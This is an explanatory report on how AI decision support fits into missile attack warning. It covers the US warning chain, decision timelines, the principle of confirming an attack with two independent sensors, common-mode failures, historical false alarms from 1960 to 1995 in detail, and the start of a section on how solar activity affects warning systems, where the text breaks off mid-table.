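# How AI decision support for missile attack warning should behave when its sensors fail together

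## How does a missile warning reach a decision-maker, and where does AI come in?

A missile early warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a country uses to detect and assess a missile attack before the missiles land. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War, and China's is more recent. These systems matter because national leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and would base that decision largely on sensor data.

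Computers have been part of attack warning almost from the start. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes SAGE, an American air defence system of the late 1950s that connected its control centres through one of the first computer networks. Older programs follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer machine-learning programs learn their behaviour from examples. People call both AI, and "AI decision support" covers any software that filters, combines or interprets warning data, or suggests actions, for decision-makers.

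### From the launch to the president

The American system is by far the best documented. Its first evidence of an attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume while its engines burn during the first few minutes of flight, the boost phase. The current satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, observe launches worldwide from very high orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the US Space Force is preparing their replacements.

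The satellites send their data to a ground station at Buckley in Colorado, where crews and computers turn raw detections into event reports. The best public account of this stage is Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, which examines a partly redacted 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into three tasks. Detection means picking a launch out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Most of this work is routine, and an uneventful shift at Buckley brings between six and 20 missile launches.

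Once the engines stop, the missile coasts through space and ground radars take over. The large warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They bounce radio waves off the object itself, so they can measure its path and predict where it will come down.

Satellite and radar reports then go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace warning. Its staff match the reports against each other, and its commander judges whether North America is under attack. Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot make the assessment. Part of the system at this stage exists only to prevent one report from being mistaken for two. Each message travels over both a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack, and a processor deletes the second copy. The instruction also names an error, "double release", in which a station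 reports one real missile under two track numbers.

If the assessment points to an attack, or just to an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service's companion primer on launch authority, these advisers describe the attack and set out the options. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Very few events come close to this point. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis showing that routine conferences about missile displays more than doubled after the late 1970s, while only six events led to a formal threat assessment conference.

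### How many minutes there are

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten of those 30 minutes to decide how to respond.

That estimate can be roughly reconstructed from published figures. The NZ Herald quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, as saying that satellites would detect the plume of a possible North Korean launch within one minute and radars in Alaska would follow within a few minutes. Radar confirmation takes longer for a missile coming over the Arctic from Russia. The first American ballistic missile radars, of the early 1960s, gave 15 minutes' notice of an attack, about halfway through the 30-minute flight, according to the National Security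 Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The National Security Archive (2019) also cites a 1975 report by the RAND think tank, which found that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Subtracting 15 minutes for radar confirmation and seven for the American missiles to reach high altitude leaves eight minutes to assess the warning, confer and decide.

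By the same calculation, the timing is much tighter for a submarine-launched missile. Subtracting seven minutes from fifteen again leaves eight, but detection and radar confirmation must also fit within those eight minutes. The numbers come from different decades, and modern radars may perform better than older ones, so the calculation shows only the rough scale of the problem.

Estimates of how long the last step takes differ slightly. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Blair allows about a minute for the Pentagon to send the order, two minutes for land-based missiles to fire and 15 for submarines. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives 60 seconds for land-based missiles and 12 minutes for submarines, and suggests that the president's briefing might last less than a minute. Blair adds that nobody can reverse the order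 once it is sent.

### Why anyone would launch on a warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. American sources often use the closely related term "launch under attack". The rationale is that an enemy who strikes first might destroy land-based missiles in their fixed silos. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, released by the National Security Archive, called launch on warning the best military answer to the threat that Soviet submarine missiles posed to those silos. Infrared satellites made the option more practical in the early 1970s by giving minutes more warning than radar alone.

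Launching under attack is optional. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may "ride out" an attack and retaliate later with the forces that survive, and that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that the United States need not rely on launching under attack. Critics would drop the option entirely. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer depends on speed, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, which such an attack cannot reach. Defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning information as an all-out attack.

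That last reply is important, and it depends on an ambiguous warning looking ambiguous. Software that presented doubtful detections as clear and certain would remove the cue the defenders are counting on.

### False alarms, misses and the second sensor

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss). Engineers can reduce one type of error by moving the threshold at which the system reports an attack, but this increases the other, and they cannot eliminate both. According to Strategic Command's instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reaches zero.

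The American military sets the warning threshold differently for different users. Commanders in a region such as the Middle East face short-range missiles that arrive within minutes, so they have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Strategic warning, the kind that might lead to a nuclear decision, must be both timely and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that real information is ever both, and notes that the two kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and ground stations.

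The main protection against a strategic false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with "two independent information sources using different physical principles", in the official wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Usually one source detects infrared heat and the other detects radar reflections. The method is sound because sunlight glinting off a cloud, for example, may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but will not return a radar echo on a ballistic path. However, it delays confirmation until the missile comes into the second sensor's view, and it makes a missed attack more likely if either sensor is out of action.

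Accounts differ on where in the chain dual phenomenology applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* puts the requirement later, before a retaliatory launch. The 2011 instruction allows a single sensor system or its operator to notify command centres, which suggests that senior officers could hear of an attack before a second sensor had detected it. Given the president's sole authority, the rule seems to govern how officers assess and describe an attack, and nothing public suggests that it can block a launch.

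Two sensors protect against a fault in one of them, but they do much less against a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate sensors or channels fail at the same time. Suppose a traveller buys a second bedside clock as a check on the first and plugs both into the wall. A short power cut in the night resets both to midnight. In the morning the clocks show the same wrong time, and their agreement gives the traveller a reason to trust it.

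Satellites and radars work on different physics, but their reports pass through some of the same computers on the way to the same people. The instruction rates the condition of the infrared and radar systems separately, by coverage: green if a system covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. These ratings do not show whether the data from the covered area are correct.

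### What is known of Russia and China

Public knowledge of the other two large systems is patchy. Postol (2022), a physicist at MIT, estimated that Russian leaders would get about seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an American submarine-launched missile, and only a quarter to a third of the warning time that American leaders have. According to Postol, the newest Russian satellites still look towards the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile stands out against black space, and so do not provide worldwide coverage. This is one analyst's assessment from four years ago. If it still holds, Russia would have only radar evidence of some attacks, with no infrared report to check it against.

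The main public source on China's warning system is the Pentagon. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary of its December 2025 report, the Pentagon believes China has infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. It assesses that these let China launch a counterstrike before an incoming first strike detonates. That would bring China close to launch on warning, with the same exposure to false signals and time pressure that the United States and the Soviet Union faced. Saltini and colleagues add that China can adopt new technology faster because it has little Cold War hardware to work around.

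Software is the least documented part of both countries' warning systems. The available accounts describe radars and satellites, which outsiders can observe, but contain very little about how Russian or Chinese computers combine the data or whether they use machine learning.

### Four jobs for AI

AI could filter tracks, combine sensor data, assess intent and suggest actions along this chain. As of the end of 2026, the United States uses rule-based software for the first two, and machine-learning versions are in development or out for bids. In the public record, AI that assesses intent or suggests actions for nuclear warning is only a proposal.

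Filtering means deciding whether a hot spot or a radar echo is a missile. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In November 2026, Agahi still treated the software's success as an open question.

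The best evidence on combining sensors comes from a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held in February 2025 with 30 people from government, research and policy. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a broad understanding among them that AI was already in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. "Classic AI", meaning programmed rules, merges the early warning data. According to the report, the military is probably exploring machine learning too, but it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. This evidence is limited because the report summarizes an unclassified discussion that is now almost two years old. Saltini and colleagues similarly describe automated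 threat assessment algorithms already processing the raw sensor feeds, though they acknowledge that secrecy forced them to infer parts of their account.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers and communications equipment that handle warning data, not in the sensors. That makes it hard to accept without qualification the workshop participants' view that early warning is a low-stakes use of AI.

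Once a launch has been detected, assessing intent means judging whether it is a test, a strike on a neighbour, or the start of a larger attack. Agahi argues that this judgement depends on political and military context that AI systems may lack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train a model on, so a system that learned from other crises could misread the current one. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is nevertheless building AI into systems that predict launches, as part of a doctrine called "left of launch" that aims to stop missiles while they are still on the ground. The article's tone is openly alarmed, and predicting a launch from intelligence is a different task from interpreting one that satellites have already detected.

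Saltini and colleagues report that software at Strategic Command and NORAD already presents options and their consequences to leaders under time pressure. They expect AI to go further and recommend courses of action within moments, with human commanders making the final decision, as the United States promises in its policy. Dumbacher is more cautious about how far this has gone. Most current modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and does not necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions are planning, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning.

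### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, invited companies to propose a system that would turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The project, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is the clearest public sign of what the Pentagon wants to buy. Responses were due by 24 September.

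The Pentagon's request is for a system that identifies space and missile threats in general. It is not a nuclear launch system, and the request does not mention nuclear launch. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the request in the context of the missile and drone wars in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked operators must quickly decide which targets to use scarce interceptors on. The request is still relevant to nuclear warning because some radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and because it specifies what a military buyer now expects from software that combines sensors.

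The software must take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal operation and bursts of up to about five gigabytes. It must display data within five seconds of their arrival, with a goal of two seconds. Each output must include visible reasoning, a confidence score and its provenance, which is a record of the sensors, links and processing steps the information came through.

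The results go to human operators as visual displays and to other machines through a direct data connection, which the Defense Innovation Unit wants "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The alerts must suit an analyst who takes part in each step, a person who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated process. The arrangement affects how a confidence score is used, because an analyst can check where a score of 90 per cent came from, while an automated process will compare it with a threshold and proceed.

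A five-second limit is sensible for short-range missiles. It saves very little time when a nuclear missile takes half an hour to arrive, because the minutes are spent on discussion between people and on waiting for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon, which software cannot speed up.

Asking for confidence scores and provenance is a step forward, because without them nobody downstream could tell a well-supported alert from a poor one. But the request does not define what a score must mean, or require that alerts scored at 90 per cent be right nine times in ten. Companies must supply documentation so that the government can evaluate their models, but a demonstrated ability to validate performance against realistic test cases is listed only among the features that would make a bid stand out. One mandatory item calls for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects "in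 degraded data environments". A supplier could meet that requirement with software that extracts more from poor data, or with software that reports high confidence when the data do not justify it, and the two would look the same on an operator's screen.

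## What do past false alarms show about faults that sensors and displays share?

Warning systems have many times reported missile attacks that were not happening, and six cases between 1960 and 1995 have become the standard examples. In some, a sensor detected something real but harmless. In others, the sensors worked correctly, and the error came from a computer or telephone line between them and the people receiving the warnings. Declassified American memos document the alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute, but the other four cases are known mainly from later accounts. Even for the 1979 and 1980 alarms, several of the most often repeated details do not match the documents.

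### Moon echoes and a single relay station

One of the first American radars for detecting missiles over the Arctic stood at Thule in Greenland. In October 1960 it picked up echoes from the Moon, and the warning system reported them as a missile attack. Staff quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse it sends. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and come back, and by then the radar has sent many more. Software designed only for nearby objects can match the late echo to a recent pulse and so place the Moon at the range of a missile. A second radar of the same design, pointing at the same part of the sky, would probably have produced the same error. Retellings often add that officers were reassured by something no radar could have shown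 them, that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week.

In November 1961, a communications failure cut off Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, from NORAD and the Thule radar at the same moment. Public documentation is thin, but by the usual account, SAC had several separate circuits to guard against such a loss, so silence on all of them looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews prepared to take off. A bomber on patrol near Thule then reported by radio that the base was still there. The circuits all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

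SAC's reasoning was sound, given what its staff believed about the circuits. If the lines had been independent, they would have been very unlikely to all fail together by accident, and enemy action would have been a reasonable guess. But because the lines met at one relay station, losing all of them was hardly stronger evidence of an attack than losing one.

### A test scenario on the live screens

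On 9 November 1979 the display at NORAD's headquarters showed a test scenario of a mass Soviet missile attack as if it were real. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as their designers had intended.

The fullest official explanation is a memo that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon noticed a discrepancy within about a minute, because they received some data directly from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing to match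 the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. The Pentagon's duty staff called a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

In the meantime, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Popular accounts describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and nuclear bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered increased alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown's version is probably more reliable. He had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could easily check his claims.

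According to a National Security Archive headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is the opposite of Brown's account, very likely because the headline is missing the word "no".

The best-known explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, is also doubtful. The National Security Archive points out that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of money.

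Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Within four months, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a radar computer treated a simulated target as real, and that on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Neither error led to any military reaction. On 6 March the participants recognised the error at once because they had 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights and an open voice line. The new precautions had made sure that people knew a test was going on, but had not kept test data out of the live system.

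The November scenario was dangerous because its programmers had written it to look like a Soviet attack, so the missiles appeared in a believable pattern. The same picture appeared at several command posts, which the Union of Concerned Scientists gives as one reason staff could not dismiss it as a local glitch. But one computer was feeding all those screens, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real. The only independent evidence came from the direct lines from the sensors.

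### Brzezinski's telephone call

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, who said he heard it from Brzezinski. By his account, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

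Because Gates's story ends with exercise tapes in the computer, the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November 1979. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association gave the same date in the IPS version of his essay, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The current version, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), dates the call to 3 June 1980. According to a note, Kimball revised the essay in March 2020 in light of newly declassified documents.

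The June 1980 alarm fits better than the November one. Histories usually put the November alarm in the middle of the morning, Washington time, although UPI (2019) describes analysts looking at their monitors at 3 a.m. that day. The June alarm began between two and three in the morning, and Odom listened to that night's conference, which he described to Brzezinski as "eerie". The total of 2,200 is also suggestive, because it contains only twos and zeros, the digits the June fault produced.

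The June date does not settle everything, because Kimball's corrected version still blames simulation software, which caused the November alarm. The archives do confirm a call on a third night, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but it went to Odom. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a warning radar had reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call in June 1980, but the version in circulation seems to merge memories of two or three alarms, so it is weak evidence of how close anyone came to recommending retaliation.

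### How often the system raised a question

After the alarms of June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president, and nobody had convened one by October 1980.

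There were 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about 12 a day. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, including the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

The other two began with objects or signals outside the computers. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's predicted landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The detection was correct, but the predicted path made the missile look like a threat.

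The fourth was the October radar report that woke Odom. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that one of three west-coast radars had indicated a launch "with high confidence". The senators attributed the report to a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two days later the cause was still unknown, and Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that a falling space object seemed less probable, partly because the radar's software should have been able to recognise one. Later investigation may have confirmed the senators' explanation. Whatever the cause, the radar's high confidence did not show that a missile existed.

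In June 1978, a computer error at the PARCS radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. PARCS was one of the last sensors that an incoming missile would reach. An attack that appeared there first would have had to pass the earlier sensors undetected, so Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered the likelihood of an attack very low from the start. The order in which sensors respond is therefore evidence of whether an attack is real, and software can check it.

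These counts exclude the type of fault that matters most here, false data from a failed computer or communications device, which was categorized separately. All 3,703 routine conferences followed a real physical signal or a change in the sensors' configuration. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that false data from failed devices might occur two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980, so we cannot calculate a reliable failure rate from the period.

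### June 1980: zeros that became twos

NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts so that each post could see that its line was working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including fields for the numbers of submarine-launched and land-based missiles. Those fields normally contained zeros.

A small computer called a multiplexer formatted NORAD's results as messages and sent them out. When one of its chips failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with twos in messages meant to show that the line was working. It did this at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients. Three zeros might become 002 or 200, and the recipients' screens automatically displayed a false attack by that many missiles.

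NORAD's display stayed clear because its data came by another route. This protected NORAD's judgement, but it also meant that the officers responsible for deciding whether North America was under attack could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

The first sign came on 28 May and lasted six seconds. The senators' public report does not cover it, and historians learned of it only when Brown's memo to Carter became public. That memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), is the best source for the numbers on the screens. Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), gives a timed chronology and confirms which screens stayed blank.

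| Time | SAC, Nebraska | Pentagon | Alternate command post, Maryland | NORAD, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June, at the start | 2, then 200 | none | none | none |
| 3 June, after 6 minutes | 2,020 | none | none | none |
| 3 June, after 12 minutes | not given | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

The accounts differ on when missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display. Budura reports that some "non-threat" missiles appeared there about four minutes before SAC's alarm began, and a fact sheet written the next day implies that the Pentagon also saw the early submarine-launched missiles. According to Brown's later memo, the display was blank until the twelfth minute.

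The alarm of 3 June began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of any launch. Less than two minutes after the first display, SAC's duty controller ordered the alert crews to go to their bombers and tankers and start the engines. Brown explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

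Meanwhile, the president's emergency command aircraft had taxied into take-off position at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, and the senior watch officer held it there. This comes from the fact sheet, which Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown after Carter had read it.

The false missiles then appeared again. SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and six minutes later the Pentagon's display began to show 200. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, and about a minute into it NORAD assessed the information as false. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. By then, according to the senators, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong.

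Ten minutes after calling the first conference, the duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference. The senators explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference triggered its own procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

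The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each of the June alarms had lasted about three minutes. NORAD took roughly that long on 3 June to report that everything was clear, and getting everyone to act on that report took the rest of the 32 minutes.

### The repeat on 6 June

Over the next three days NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. It also installed software to catch any false message before it went out. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it.

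SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, about two minutes after the first false missiles appeared. This time the Pentagon's missile display conference lasted only two minutes, and NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the false numbers began and 13 minutes after the conference ended.

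A 1981 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, apparently recorded a threat assessment conference on 6 June as well. That seems to be a mistake. The White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level, and neither NORAD's chronology nor the senators' list includes a second such conference in June.

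The official cause was a faulty 46-cent chip, and the evidence for this is good but incomplete. Engineers at Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible, and the fault appeared only when NORAD was using the same computer configuration. However, random twos cannot easily explain a display of 9,000 missiles or of six. In July, Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

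### What convinced the staff

Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any logical pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing significantly different attacks.

In November 1979, a realistic scenario appeared on several screens, so only the absence of sensor detections would have helped. In the chip incident, the other two clues, disagreement between screens and an illogical pattern, depended on how the chip happened to fail. It altered each command post's message separately and at random, so the numbers were absurd and the screens disagreed. A fault slightly earlier in the chain, before the computer made separate copies of the message, could have shown every command post the same number of missiles. The screens would then have agreed, and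 if the number had also been steady and plausible, the staff would have had neither clue.

A program that averaged the conflicting counts, removed the impossible ones and displayed a single best estimate would have hidden two of the three reasons for doubt. Treating NORAD's message as another sensor's report would have been even worse, because the message contained no new observation of the sky.

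SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The northern radars, which would track land-based missiles coming over the Arctic, reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display attributed 2,020 missiles to the northern radars, SAC could check the satellite data directly but had to ask NORAD about the radars.

### The repairs

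NORAD changed the filler message to report only the state of the line, with no missile numbers. If a message with missile numbers went out, an alarm would sound in NORAD's command post. A new display there showed what NORAD was sending to the other command posts. The command posts also kept a voice line open so that an officer could immediately say that a screen was wrong.

Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from a message and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, the message changed on the way. The check cannot detect an error that occurs before the sender calculates the code, so a multiplexer that inserted the twos before that step would send a false message with a valid code. NORAD therefore also needed the new programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.

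NORAD temporarily switched to its backup computer, which used completely different hardware and software. A second copy of the same machine would have given less protection against a design fault, because both copies would have had it. The switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. In September 1980 it opened a test facility that was electrically and physically separate from the live system, a kind of facility it had failed to get money for before the November alarm.

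The instructions for SAC's duty officer also changed. Before June, he was to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, he would in most conditions first compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD had expressed some confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived.

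### Did the system work?

The senators concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The electronics produced false information, but people recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. The senators believed that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war, and that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent step because many further decisions would have been needed before an attack.

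The same records can also be read as procedure prevailing over evidence. SAC's crews started their engines although the sensors showed nothing and, if the senators' account is in the right order, after NORAD had said so by telephone. They did it again three days later, when everyone knew that the system was producing false messages. The Pentagon escalated a conference about data that nobody believed, and an aircraft took off in response to a threat that NORAD's commander had already ruled out. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, does not describe this very well, because the officers doubted the machine but still followed the checklist.

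The senators are right about the outcome they cared about most. Nothing in the declassified papers suggests that anyone was preparing to launch a weapon. But the evidence better supports the view that the steps in between were not entirely appropriate. The repairs are part of that evidence, since there would have been little reason to change the rule if it had been entirely appropriate to start the engines before comparing NORAD's message with the sensors.

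Some officials were less satisfied than the senators. Brown had called the warning system "fundamentally sound" after the November alarm. In June he told Carter that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious", although he still trusted the human safeguards. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

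The political scientist Scott Sagan later criticised officials for blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes when the system's design was at fault, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. He also pointed out that the same false alarm could have gone worse during a crisis or during Soviet missile tests. If tests had been under way, officials would not have had the most useful clue of June 1980, which was that the sensors showed no launches.

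Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, failing to respond to a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Brown wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a true one. If designers responded to June 1980 only by making software less likely to raise an alarm, they would make that problem worse.

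### Sunlight in 1983, and a real rocket in 1995

On 26 September 1983 a newly installed Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. The usual explanation is that a satellite registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false because, as he later explained, nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

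If one satellite was looking at one bank of bright clouds, its five missile reports all came from the same mistake and should not count as five pieces of evidence. Petrov's reasoning avoided this problem because it relied on his idea of how an American attack would look, not on the sensor. But the same reasoning would have been useless against a false alarm showing 500 missiles, and it could have misled him if a real attack had begun with a few.

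Kimball writes that Petrov defied military protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In other accounts, he told his superiors that the alarm was false, which still required him to reject the computer's warning. No archive comparable to the American one is available to show which account is correct.

The Norwegian case of 25 January 1995 is different because the radars worked correctly. Russian radars detected a large research rocket launched off the coast of Norway, and its flight looked like the opening of an American nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response. By the usual account, Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators.

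A radar check might have exposed the 1983 error, but in 1995 a second type of sensor would have made matters worse. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected a real rocket plume and correctly confirmed the radar detection. The Russians needed the Norwegian notice, which explained the rocket's purpose.

The table sorts the six cases by where the main fault lay. The categories overlap, since better software could have rejected the Moon in 1960, and sunlight caused a false alarm in 1983 only because of how the satellite and its computers handled it.

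| Location of the fault | Case | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Thule radar, October 1960 | The system took echoes from the Moon for missiles | Staff judgement; public details are thin |
| Sensor | Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Sunlight on high clouds looked like rocket plumes | Five missiles made no sense as a first strike |
| Processing | NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A test scenario entered the live display and spread to other command posts | Direct satellite and radar data showed no attack |
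| Link | SAC's lost circuits, November 1961 | Supposedly separate lines ran through one relay station | A bomber near Thule reported that the base was intact |
| Link | NORAD's messages, May and June 1980 | A faulty chip put twos in place of zeros | No sensor detections, illogical numbers and conflicting displays |
| Interpretation | Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Radar operators did not know that a real rocket was harmless | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

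## How can the Sun disturb satellites and radars at the same time?

The faults of 1961, 1979 and 1980 each began in a single relay station or computer. Space weather, meaning disturbances from the Sun that affect the upper atmosphere and technology, acts on a much larger scale. Within a few days, one eruption can disturb radars on two continents, satellite electronics and the radio links between command posts.

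The effects of a solar eruption begin at different times, but each can last for hours or days, so a later one often begins before an earlier one has ended. Light and radio waves from the eruption take about eight minutes to reach Earth. Fast particles take between 20 minutes and a few hours, and the cloud of magnetised gas that causes a geomagnetic storm usually takes two to four days. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) gives these travel times.

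| What reaches Earth | Delay | What it disturbs | Usual result | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio burst | 8 minutes | Radars and GPS receivers on the daylight side | Blindness, sometimes false echoes | No method for a particular burst |
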